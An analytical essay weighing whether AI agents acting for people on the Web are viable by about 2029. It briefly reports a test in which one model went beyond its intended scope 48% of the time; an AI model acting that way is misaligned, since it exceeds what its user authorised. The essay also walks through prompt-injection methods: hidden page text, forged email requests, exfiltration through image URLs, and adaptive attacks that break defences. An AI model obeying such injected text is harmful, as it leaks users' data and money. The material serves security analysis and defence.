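# Whether an Agentic Web Is Viable in the Near Term Given Current Security

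## What an agentic Web is and what would make it viable

The agentic Web is a proposed next stage of the World Wide Web in which AI agents, more than people, read pages, use services, deal with other agents and spend money for their users. The Web developed on the assumption that its users were people. Search-engine crawlers were the main exception, and they only read pages. In an agentic Web, people would still decide what they want, but software would carry out most of the steps. By October 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all launched or announced personal agents, according to HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos*. Meta advertises its agent, Muse, for sending emails, booking accommodation, buying tickets and filling in forms. People disagree about whether this is secure enough for very large numbers of users over the next few years,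 in large part because they use "agent", "agentic Web" and "viable" to mean different things.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) settled on almost the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after avoiding the word for a couple of years, during which he collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter.

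A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. To let it act on the Web, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called a harness, which gives the model a list of tools, such as opening a page, clicking a button, or typing into a box. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result to everything the model has received so far. The model produces its next output from this longer input, and the loop repeats until a stopping condition ends the run. The accumulated input also serves as the agent's short-term memory.

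Suppose a user tells an agent to book a hotel room in Chicago for two nights, under $200 a night. The model first requests a search. The harness returns a page of results, and the model then asks to open the page of a hotel at $185. A $30 nightly fee listed there brings the price to $215, so the agent goes back to the results and tries a hotel at $170 with no fee. It fills in the dates and the guest's name and presses the button that leads to payment. There it either pauses for the user's approval or submits the card details itself. The task might take a dozen turns, and on nearly every turn the model receives new text written by strangers, such as hotels, advertisers and guests who left reviews.

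Some agents read the code behind a page, while others work from screenshots of it. MolmoWeb 2, an open agent from the Allen Institute for AI, uses screenshots. To run a search, it finds the search box in a screenshot, types, and works out the next step from a screenshot of the results, according to HeadTopics' *ウェブサイトを人間のように見て操作するオープンなAIエージェント「MolmoWeb 2」が登場*. An agent that reads the code can take in text that the page never displays to a person.

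Where the agent runs matters too. HotNews.ro reported that Muse has its own virtual workspace and returns to the user when it needs approval. An agentic browser is a browser or browser extension whose built-in agent can click, type and submit in the user's logged-in sessions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, both from 2025, are examples. This is very convenient for the hotel errand because the browser already has access to the user's travel account, loyalty number and saved card, but it probably also has access to their email and bank accounts.

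Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that it is naive to treat an agent as just another user. An agent stands between a person and the network, which creates the "principal-agent" problem that social scientists know from brokers, estate agents and elected officials. The go-between works with incomplete information and can drift from what the client wanted. Engineers call the user's grant of authority, with its scope, limits and expiry, a delegation. A delegation to book a hotel room for "under $200 a night" doesn't specify whether the user would accept a non-refundable rate or a shared bathroom, so an agent can book the wrong room even when no attacker is involved.

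### Advice, agents on the human Web, and agents dealing with agents

The most ambitious definition of the agentic Web comes from *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It describes an internet where, alongside ordinary human use, software agents act as go-betweens that persistently plan, coordinate and carry out tasks, sites and services are open to agents, and agents deal with one another continuously. People remain the "end users", while agents become "mid users" that do the navigating and processing. In the paper's example, a traveller booking a flight on the traditional Web visits sites, sets filters, compares tabs and decides. On the agentic Web, the traveller names a destination, a weekend and a budget, and an agent books the ticket, "requiring no further user intervention". This is a strong condition, because the traveller might have noticed something odd before the ticket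 was booked.

IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, brought the idea to a wider readership in October 2025 with an article by Edd Gent that drew on Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Barry's (2025) summary in *The Agentic Web*, the article's thesis is that agents will become the primary users of the Web, and that a user's agent will talk directly to a website's agent, exchanging far more data than a person could handle. Gent also described leaks of private information and the manipulation of agents as serious risks, and wrote that large technical and trust problems had to be solved before wide adoption. Song also co-wrote the paper by Yang and colleagues, so the two accounts are not independent.

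*What Is The Agentic Web?*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, defines the term more loosely, as whatever share of Web traffic, infrastructure and protocols serves agents, a fourth class of visitor after humans, search crawlers and scripts. The agentic Web already exists by that definition, but mostly doesn't by that of Yang and colleagues. The two definitions can be reconciled by separating three degrees, based on how much of the errand the software does.

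At the mildest degree, a person uses advice from an AI. The user asks a chatbot for Chicago hotels under $200, gets four names, opens a booking site and pays. A bad answer may waste some time or lead to a dull room, but only the user can make the payment.

One degree further, an agent uses sites built for people. It opens the same booking site, reads the same pages and presses the same buttons, with the user's account and card. The site's operator doesn't have to cooperate or even know. The title of Huckins (2026), *La web agéntica ya está aquí*, means "the agentic Web is already here", and this claim seems to rest mainly on this degree. *MIT Technology Review* (Corky, 2026), a forum post that quotes Huckins's article in English, includes a remark by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that people thought they would have to build a bridge for agents, but the agents could already cross.

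In the furthest degree, agents deal with other agents. Instead of using the booking page, the user's agent asks the hotel's agent for a price, perhaps negotiates, and pays through a system that both sides recognise. *WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling for a Web designed for agents, beyond agents that can navigate the existing one. Its small example is a fictional airline, WebAir, which publishes a signed package for agents alongside its human-facing pages. The package describes a workflow and the resources it needs, and the user's own software decides what to permit. In a test with an OpenAI model, the agent read the user's travel profile, made one flight search and three requests for fare rules, and finished in about 19 seconds. The purchase tool only simulates a sale. Investors are funding other parts of an agentic Web, with four startups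 that build search, messaging and data services for agents raising $515 million in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet*. Agents that deal with each other also need agent protocols, the shared technical standards by which agents reach tools, sites, payment systems and one another.

A Web is fully agentic when agents acting for people are major users of it and deal with one another directly. But most agents available to ordinary people today work on sites built for humans, and most of the security problems over the next few years will probably occur there.

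### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. On the Web, the text is hidden in pages, emails or tool output, so the user may never see it.

A hotel adds a line to its web page, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to call its breakfast legendary. A user asks an agent for three hotels under $200 and gets a sensible list that describes one hotel's breakfast as legendary. This does the user no harm, but the hotel has written part of the agent's answer. Someone could use the same method to try to make the agent choose that hotel or pass on the user's phone number.

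*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why engineers can't simply fix prompt injection by comparing it to an older attack. In SQL injection, a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Engineers learned to send the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the hotel's page as one run of text, and current models enforce no security boundary inside it. Training can make a model less likely to obey the page, but can't guarantee that it won't. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC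 advises accepting that the flaw may never go away entirely and working to reduce its impact.

The same-origin policy, a browser rule that dates from 1995, is a good defence against hostile pages. It stops one website from reading another's data, so someone with email open in one tab and a hotel site in another has little reason to fear that the hotel's code will read the inbox. But the policy restricts only the code that pages run. The user can still read an email and type part of it into the hotel's form.

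An agentic browser acts with the user's permissions. If a line on a hotel's page gets the agent to open the user's inbox and paste a message into the "special requests" box, each step looks like an ordinary user action. The same-origin policy doesn't apply because the data travels through the agent. In a later talk, *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI*, Song and White describe the wider problem that more flexible agents have a larger attack surface. That flexibility is also what people want from an agent.

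Advertising to agents may be hard to distinguish from attacking them. Song expects marketers to go after "agents' attention" instead of people's, the news site ForkLog reported in December 2025, and Yang and colleagues think it reasonable to expect an advertising industry aimed at agents. The legendary breakfast is not far from what search-engine optimisers have done for years, so even respectable businesses will have reasons to write text that steers agents.

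### What "near term" and "viable" mean

"Near term" means until roughly 2029, about three years from December 2026. "Viable" is harder to define, and people who argue about the agentic Web often switch between three meanings of it.

"Viable" could mean technically possible, meaning that some agent can sometimes find a room and book it. Agents already do errands like that, so by this definition the question is mostly settled.

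Another is safety for ordinary users at scale. The expected loss from attacks is roughly the product of four numbers: how many tasks agents run, what fraction of them meet hostile content, how often the attack then works (the attack success rate), and how much a successful attack costs. As an invented example, suppose agents make ten million bookings a day, one in 10,000 meets a hostile page, the attack works one time in a hundred, and each success costs $500. That gives ten hijacked bookings and a loss of $5,000 a day, a small fraction of a cent per booking, which a business could easily absorb. But attackers respond to profit, so hostile pages may become more common. If one booking in a hundred meets one, the loss is $500,000 a day, or five cents a booking. If the agent can also reach the user's bank, so that a success costs $5,000, the loss is fifty cents a booking, and some customers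 lose their savings. A low attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that agents are safe, because what an agent can reach when an attack works matters just as much.

The remaining meaning of "viable" is that agents are accepted: the hotel's site lets the agent in, the bank honours the charge, and an insurer or another institution covers the loss when things go wrong. Acceptance and safety do not always go together. A shop may block an agent however safe it is, and ForkLog reported that Amazon has demanded that Perplexity keep its agentic browser out of Amazon's store. A bank can also accept agents by passing the risk to customers, which does not make the agents any safer. According to PYMNTS, Wells Fargo makes customers responsible for the agents that act for them.

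The question is therefore whether, by about 2029, large numbers of ordinary people can hand agents errands like the hotel booking without more fraud and error than users, websites, banks and insurers will accept.

### Security maturity

An agentic Web will still have security flaws in 2029, but it can be viable without removing them all. Security maturity describes how well people understand the threats to a system, test its defences, detect its failures and decide who bears its losses. A mature system can still have flaws.

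Payment cards are a mature technology with a well-known design flaw. The number that identifies an account is also much of what a thief needs to spend from it online. Banks respond by scoring transactions as they happen, blocking cards and reversing charges, and card network rules determine whether the merchant or the bank pays. In the United States, federal law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. People keep using cards despite continuing fraud because, for most of them, a stolen number means an annoying phone call.

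Email's original design let any sender put any name in the "from" line, and phishing is still around decades later. Filters and sender checks catch much of it, and sensible companies don't change a supplier's bank details based on an email alone. Email is much worse than cards at assigning losses, since a firm that pays a forged invoice often has to absorb the cost.

Agents seem immature by comparison. The threat is fairly well understood, as the NCSC's warning shows, but defences lag behind. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that participants at the institute's workshop found thinking about governance further along for models than for agents. Organisations still rely on guardrails around the model and leave weaknesses in the surrounding system unaddressed. Participants mostly suggested conventional engineering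 remedies, such as narrow permissions, a budget for each run and human sign-off for high-impact actions.

Detection gets harder as agents deal with other agents. IST's *Q&A* points out that information can degrade as it passes between them, errors can compound, and it becomes difficult to trace where something went wrong. If the user's agent and the hotel's agent make a mistaken $900 booking and nobody can tell which one introduced the mistake, the bank, the hotel and the two developers have no good way to decide who pays for the room.

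## The case that agents will soon act for people across the Web

Supporters argue that an agentic Web could be viable by about 2029 even if no one fixes prompt injection. They say agents can already do most of what a web errand requires, and people will delegate errands because they are tedious. The Web still lacks good ways for an agent to show whom it works for and to pay safely, but the firms building them are big enough to get shops and banks to adopt them. Payment systems can limit the loss from any one mistake, and someone can insure the rest, as banks do with stolen cards. If all of this holds, agents need only be secure enough to keep losses small relative to the benefits.

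Yang, Song and colleagues attribute the shift toward agents to assistants getting better at work that takes many steps and users getting more comfortable delegating whole workflows, some of which last for days. Developers talk more about relieving people of drudgery. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, published shortly before OpenAI released its first browsing agent, Operator, in early 2025, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind said that agents would free people from mundane tasks to concentrate on relationships and personal growth. According to the article, developers also faced pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments. Most of the case comes from companies with a commercial interest in it, since Meta and OpenAI sell agents, card networks earn money when people pay by card, and retailers want the sales.

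Some critics expect the same outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who wants agents to be introduced slowly, told Scientific American that they would be useful and that their economic value would grow. He thought it might be too late to stop them by the time governments understood the dangers.

### What agents can do now

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that let its Claude model move a cursor and click buttons based on screenshots of a user's desktop. The company's video showed Claude filling in a fictional supplier form. Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, said around that time that agents should do menial tasks that someone can define very clearly.

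Benchmarks from that period support him. OSWorld, released in 2024, gives a model a real desktop with ordinary programs, sets it tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and runs a script to check whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model in the original paper completed about 12%, Anthropic's October 2024 model about 15%, and the model behind Operator 38% in January 2025. WebArena tests web navigation on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Operator's model completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 78% for people.

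OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has since overtaken people on desktop tasks, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a successor test, OSWorld 2.0, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. According to Digitalic, these figures come from simulations on the offline part of the test. That part presumably leaves out the live Web, with its logins, pop-ups and bot checks, so the scores are better evidence that an agent can work a computer than that it can complete a hotel booking online.

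Agents have also become faster at using websites. OpenAI reported that Astra, together with faster software around the model, finishes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks from real websites. OpenAI's launch examples include searching for a paediatrician or an apartment and getting an appointment at the motor vehicle office. It expects the agent to do all of these faster than the user could.

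Another way to measure progress is by how long a task an agent can finish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the best models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. The tasks were mostly in software. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and at that rate it would reach a full working day by the end of 2026. But most errands are short. A person can book a hotel room in perhaps twenty minutes, so length alone should no longer be much of an obstacle. Agents still need to be more reliable, because a 50% success rate is too low for booking travel.

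The latest gains are largely in cost. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional assignments that each take several steps. It also reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, which are closer to the errands at issue here. Falling costs matter a lot for an agentic Web because a company can't give a billion people a free agent that costs it several dollars an errand.

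Agents also seem to be getting better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the hotel errand, an agent that finds nothing under $200 might go beyond its scope by booking at $215. The test concerns the model's own judgement, though, and shows little about how it responds to hostile instructions on a page.

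The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Booking a room is much easier than doing research for Epoch, so this is stronger evidence against claims that agents can replace staff than against claims that they can run errands. Agents seem capable enough for short errands whose result a user can check at a glance, though how often they get such errands wrong in ordinary use is a separate question.

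### The personal agents of 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It was available first in the United States, through its own apps, the Web and WhatsApp. Most people can use it for free, and paid tiers for heavier use cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks*.

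According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can make bookings, fill in forms, negotiate for the user and keep working after the user closes the app. Its virtual computer in Meta's cloud stores the user's passwords, which Muse can use without seeing them. A separate agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access to give, such as whether Muse can only read email or also send it. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a log of everything it has done.

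Muse has grown fast. By about the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within six weeks of the launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that about a quarter of users used it daily and that Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. Ten million accounts is still a small fraction of Meta's audience, and many of those people have probably never let Muse spend money.

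On 29 September, OpenAI announced agents called dots. Each one runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement. Users can reach a dot in several ways, including ChatGPT, text messages and phone calls. When a dot has no assigned task, it does "proactive research" in the user's connected apps, with read-only access. In that mode it can't send messages, change what is in an app or control the browser by itself, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. The dots had a few problems in the live demonstration. They also have many competitors, including Microsoft's Autopilot, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and a startup's agent called Instinct.

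On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for purchases. It is initially available only to US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, so it reaches far fewer people than the 1.2 billion who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the agent never has access to the actual card details and that every purchase requires a security check. The user adds a card once, the dot finds the goods, and the user reviews the items, the total and the card before approving with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment, as The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains.

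These products are at the second degree of the agentic Web, in which an agent uses sites built for people, with a few direct connections to shops. They also still involve a person at the moment of payment. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has released what Yang and colleagues imagined, an agent that books a flight with no further intervention by the user. But OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases "entirely" by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance, according to a statement quoted in Dellinger's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*.

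### Whether people will hand over their errands

Savarese gave the example of a personal agent that arranges a summer holiday. It books flights, hotels and restaurants, remembers the traveller's peanut allergy and preference for window seats, and finds another airline if the best flight is full. Doing this by hand means searching many websites. An agent would save the user that work even if it were no faster than a person, because the user could do something else, such as cook dinner, while it ran.

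The saving shrinks if the user has to check everything. Approving one hotel takes seconds, but checking that the agent didn't miss a better one means redoing much of the search. So the benefit depends on trust, and most people don't yet trust agents with money. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, a company that sells identity software, in which 31% of consumers were likely to let an AI agent complete a purchase without review and 67% were unlikely to. An American Bankers Association survey cited by Dellinger found 77% concerned about letting an AI tool make payments or carry out financial transactions for them.

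Supporters can also cite the Okta survey's finding that 62% of early adopters would let an agent buy without checking. Zuckerberg said that the earliest Muse users had shown better retention the longer they used it. Both could mean that people relax with experience, but they could equally mean that trusting people sign up first and unhappy users leave, and it is too early to tell which. Uptake differs a lot between countries. In China, 39% of shoppers have already bought something with an AI agent, according to the commerce software company Global Payments, cited in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), a Reuters report.

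Meta has strong reasons to hope that people will relax. It plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases made through Muse, and Zuckerberg expects the agent eventually to bring in more per user than the several hundred dollars a year Meta earns from the average American user of its apps. *Meta Muse wickelt 51 Prozent der Agenten-Bestellungen ab* (etailment, 2026) reports that Muse carries no ads, but Instagram sends users to it with their saved posts, which often include products or ads, and Muse shortens the path back to the buy button.

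### Whether the builders can bring everyone else along

In early 2025 Gillian Hadfield, an expert on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, said that nobody had built the infrastructure to fit agents into the rules that make markets work. Much of the case that agents will soon act for people across the Web rests on how quickly large companies have since started building it. Meta uses Link, a payment service from Stripe. OpenAI built its wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and is working with several fraud-prevention companies and payment processors so that their systems recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate.

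Card networks are useful partners because they already connect banks and shops. The wallet's substitute card numbers work in existing checkouts, so a hotel that accepts cards doesn't need a new payment system. For American Express, the wallet is the first use of a set of services it designed for purchases by agents, and The Paypers reports that Luke Gebb, who runs innovation at the company, wants to extend them to more cardholders. The market is also concentrated, with Muse, Grok and ChatGPT accounting for 97% of agents' orders in the week to 22 November, according to data from the fraud-prevention company Forter that etailment published. If that holds, a retailer or a bank only has to reach terms with a few developers.

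Some retailers want agents to shop for people. *Meta Aktie* (2026), an article for investors, reports that Walmart has let Muse search for goods, fill carts and pay since 24 November. Walmart also has a commercial reason to adopt agents early. According to Adobe figures reported by Digiday, shoppers who reached American retail sites from AI tools in September were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors, whereas in August 2025 they had been 9% less likely. Most of these visitors are people following an AI's advice, so the figures show why shops want AI tools to mention them, but only indirectly why they would want agents to make purchases.

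Others have refused, and the builders so far have little power to force them. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after the launch, telling Reuters that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta declined to comment on the specific assertions. Delta and United also ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). When Reuters gave Muse $200 to buy presents for a fictional family, bot blockers stopped some of the purchases. OpenAI has already had to change course once. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, but it later shifted towards merchants' own apps and helping people find products, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026).

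Supporters can reply that retailers who refuse agents are often willing to negotiate later. Fortune reported in late November that Meta and Amazon had talked several times about connecting Muse to Amazon's marketplace, according to *Meta Aktie*. It seems plausible that other retailers would negotiate too, since none wants Walmart to get all of the agents' orders. But this suggests only that shops will agree to accept agents, not that developers can impose agents on them, and the bargaining may take much of the three years.

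### Whether someone can cap the losses

The last step makes imperfect security tolerable. In the earlier invented example, attacks that cost $500 each averaged five cents a booking once hostile pages were common. If the payment system limits each loss to $200, the average falls to two cents, which a business could easily insure.

Some payment services already limit the damage a compromised agent can do. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Link generates a card for Muse that works only once, so a stolen number is of little use. Users of ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, and approving a purchase creates a record of what they agreed to buy. None of these protections requires the model to resist prompt injection. Even if a malicious page takes full control of the agent, the attacker gets at most one payment that the user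 has approved.

This is nevertheless the weakest step, because a spending cap only limits losses that pass through the card. An agent that books hotels may also have access to the user's email, and the cap doesn't stop it from pasting a private message into a form. Such a leak can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a charge. It can also lead to a larger theft elsewhere, for instance if the message contains a code for resetting a bank password. Even proponents such as Song and White count leaked credentials and unauthorised actions among the threats to flexible agents.

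The insurance is also narrow. Meta lists damaged or lost items, price drops and returns among Link's protections for purchases through Muse, but not purchases steered by a hostile page. The Paypers gives defective items as its example of an eligible dispute under ChatGPT Wallet. A user who used a fingerprint to approve a manipulated purchase might struggle to call it unauthorised, since the record that helps in a dispute with a shop would also show that the user agreed.

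Developers would reply that they limit the agent's access as well as its spending. Muse can't see passwords, its Sentinel checks what leaves the machine, and a cautious user can leave email unconnected or allow Muse only to read it. OpenAI is starting with a small group of paying customers to learn from real purchases before expanding. These measures make the case considerably stronger than it was in 2025, when agentic browsers acted directly in a user's logged-in sessions. They also make an agent less useful. One with no access to email can't find the confirmation number for last year's hotel, and one that asks before every purchase saves less effort than the one OpenAI hopes to sell later. The spending caps are most convincing for small purchases that a person approves, but wide delegation would require them to work without that person's supervision.

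## The case that agents and the Web are not ready

Sceptics mostly agree that agents can run errands and that large companies will offer them to everyone, but they doubt that anyone can make an agent safe while it reads text from strangers. They argue that a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions on a web page. A useful agent has access to something worth stealing and a way to send it out. Attackers will keep rewording their text until it works, and can then use it on everyone who has the same agent. When agents deal with one another, errors and attacks can also spread in ways that testing a single agent wouldn't reveal. Sceptics conclude that people shouldn't yet let agents act freely in their email and bank accounts.

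Most of this case depends on the claim that language models cannot reliably ignore instructions from strangers. If they could, an agent with access to private data would be much less dangerous, and attackers would have few ways to exploit it. Some failures among interacting agents would remain, because they can happen without an attacker.

### Instructions and data arrive as one text

Google has built an agent into its Chrome browser, but its own security guidance calls it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model. Chrome for Developers (2026) published the guidance in June 2026 for WebMCP, a protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent. A hotel could use it to offer a "check availability" tool in place of a form. An attacker could put hostile instructions in the tool's description, or in a guest's comment that the tool returns from an otherwise honest site. Safety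 can't be guaranteed because the model receives all of this, along with the user's request, as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and because its output is probabilistic.

The cure for SQL injection that David C describes is the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text. A hotel's site that looks up bookings by surname gives the database a command with a gap, roughly "find the bookings under the surname ___", and the visitor's text can only fill the gap. If a visitor types a database command into the box, the database searches for it as a surname and finds no bookings.

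A language model has no such gap to fill. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the hotel's text affects the prediction through the same calculation as the user's request. Developers can put labels around the hotel's text, or train the model to give less weight to instructions inside the labels. But the labels are also tokens, and how much they help depends on the training. David C describes such methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one.

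Perfectly separating instructions from data might not even be desirable, because an agent has to change its plans based on what it reads. If a hotel's page says "choose your dates before selecting a room", a good agent does so, but it should ignore a line on the same page that asks for the user's latest emails. Telling the two apart requires judgement about what the user would want. A parameterised query doesn't require that judgement, because the database only has to compare a value, such as a surname, with its records.

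The best objection is that something can be safe without guarantees, as payment cards show. Chrome for Developers recommends several layers of protection. Ordinary code can restrict which sites the agent contacts, reject very long responses and ask the user to confirm actions. A second model, which usually never sees the hostile page, can check whether a planned action matches the user's request. David C also wants ordinary code to constrain what the system can do, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. I think the lack of guarantees means that the model can't be the only barrier, but leaves open whether other barriers are enough.

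According to David C, SQL injection attacks began in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 after SQL had become part of many websites, and are now rare. Supporters of an agentic Web can point out that the Web grew enormously while its sites were full of this flaw. But David C notes that it took a decade of breaches to make the better methods standard, and warns that developers now risk a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, which may have no equivalent cure.

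### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A "confused deputy" is a privileged system that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and how much that matters depends on the agent's privileges. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns users that an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, read content that an attacker could control, and communicate with the outside world.

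Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. If the agent can read the user's inbox and a hostile hotel page but can't send anything out, the page may cause it to open a message, but the attacker never receives it. If the agent can read and send email but never receives text from strangers, it may make mistakes, but no attacker is steering it. If it reads hostile pages and submits forms but has no private information, the forms contain nothing worth stealing.

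Ordinary errands require an agent to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. To book a room, the agent must know the guest's name and dates, read the hotel's page and submit a form. Email alone involves all three, because an inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send from it. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the user's assistant, claims that the user wants his password-reset messages forwarded to the attacker, and asks the assistant to delete them afterwards.

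The ways an agent can leak data are also easy to overlook. Even if an agent can only load images, an attacker can have it put stolen text into an image's web address, then read the text in the log of the server that receives the request.

Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and OpenAI's Operator. He reported that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes are good evidence against the sceptics because they worked without making the models better at ignoring malicious instructions.

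Willison replies that a vendor can do this only for a combination of tools it controls. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor checks the combination. GitHub's tool for the protocol combined all three elements by itself. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them. The problem hasn't gone away, and by September 2026 Willison had filed 30 posts under the "lethal trifecta" tag. OpenAI's dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, which gives users many chances to choose an unsafe combination.

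The rule is better for identifying danger than for measuring it. An agent with access to only a name and two dates meets all three conditions, even though a thief would gain little from it. The rule also covers only data theft, but an agent with permission to delete files or pay invoices can do damage without leaking anything.

### Attackers adapt, and a working attack scales

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are a poor guide to real attackers, who adapt their methods to the defence. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers from a model. In a typical attack, a program repeatedly proposed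 text, tested it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose something better. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on the user's request. "Spotlighting" marks which text to trust, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a security check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted.

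Chrome for Developers also recommends spotlighting, but only as one of several defenses. For riskier uses, it suggests encoding the untrusted text. Encoding is harder to escape than the simple markers Nasr and colleagues describe, so their result may not fully apply to it.

Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* shows that testing a defence with a single attempt can be misleading. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model plays the attacker, reads the defender's replies and changes its approach between rounds. When only the attacker's first turn was counted, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a developer who stopped testing there would think the defence was nearly perfect.

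A low attack success rate offers limited protection because attackers can try many wordings. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. An attacker who finds a working wording can reuse it on everyone who has the same agent, so even a 1% success rate can produce many victims. Willison makes a similar point about products that promise to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

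There are good objections to this. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources to find out whether a defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost a criminal. They also tested each defence alone, whereas products combine several. David C adds that attackers will probably need many failed attempts to refine an attack, and a developer who logs failed actions might notice them. But an attacker can practise on their own account before targeting a victim, and Muse is free for most users. The failed attempts would then look like the activity of one unusual customer among millions.

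Agents have security weaknesses that people don't, so the fact that people use the Web despite falling for tricks doesn't show that agents are ready for it. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepts that the attacks resemble those used on humans, but says that agents are still open to "attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". A text that works on one copy of an agent will also probably work on many others, whereas a scam that fools one person may not fool another. Since three products account for nearly all of the orders that agents place, attackers have few targets to study.

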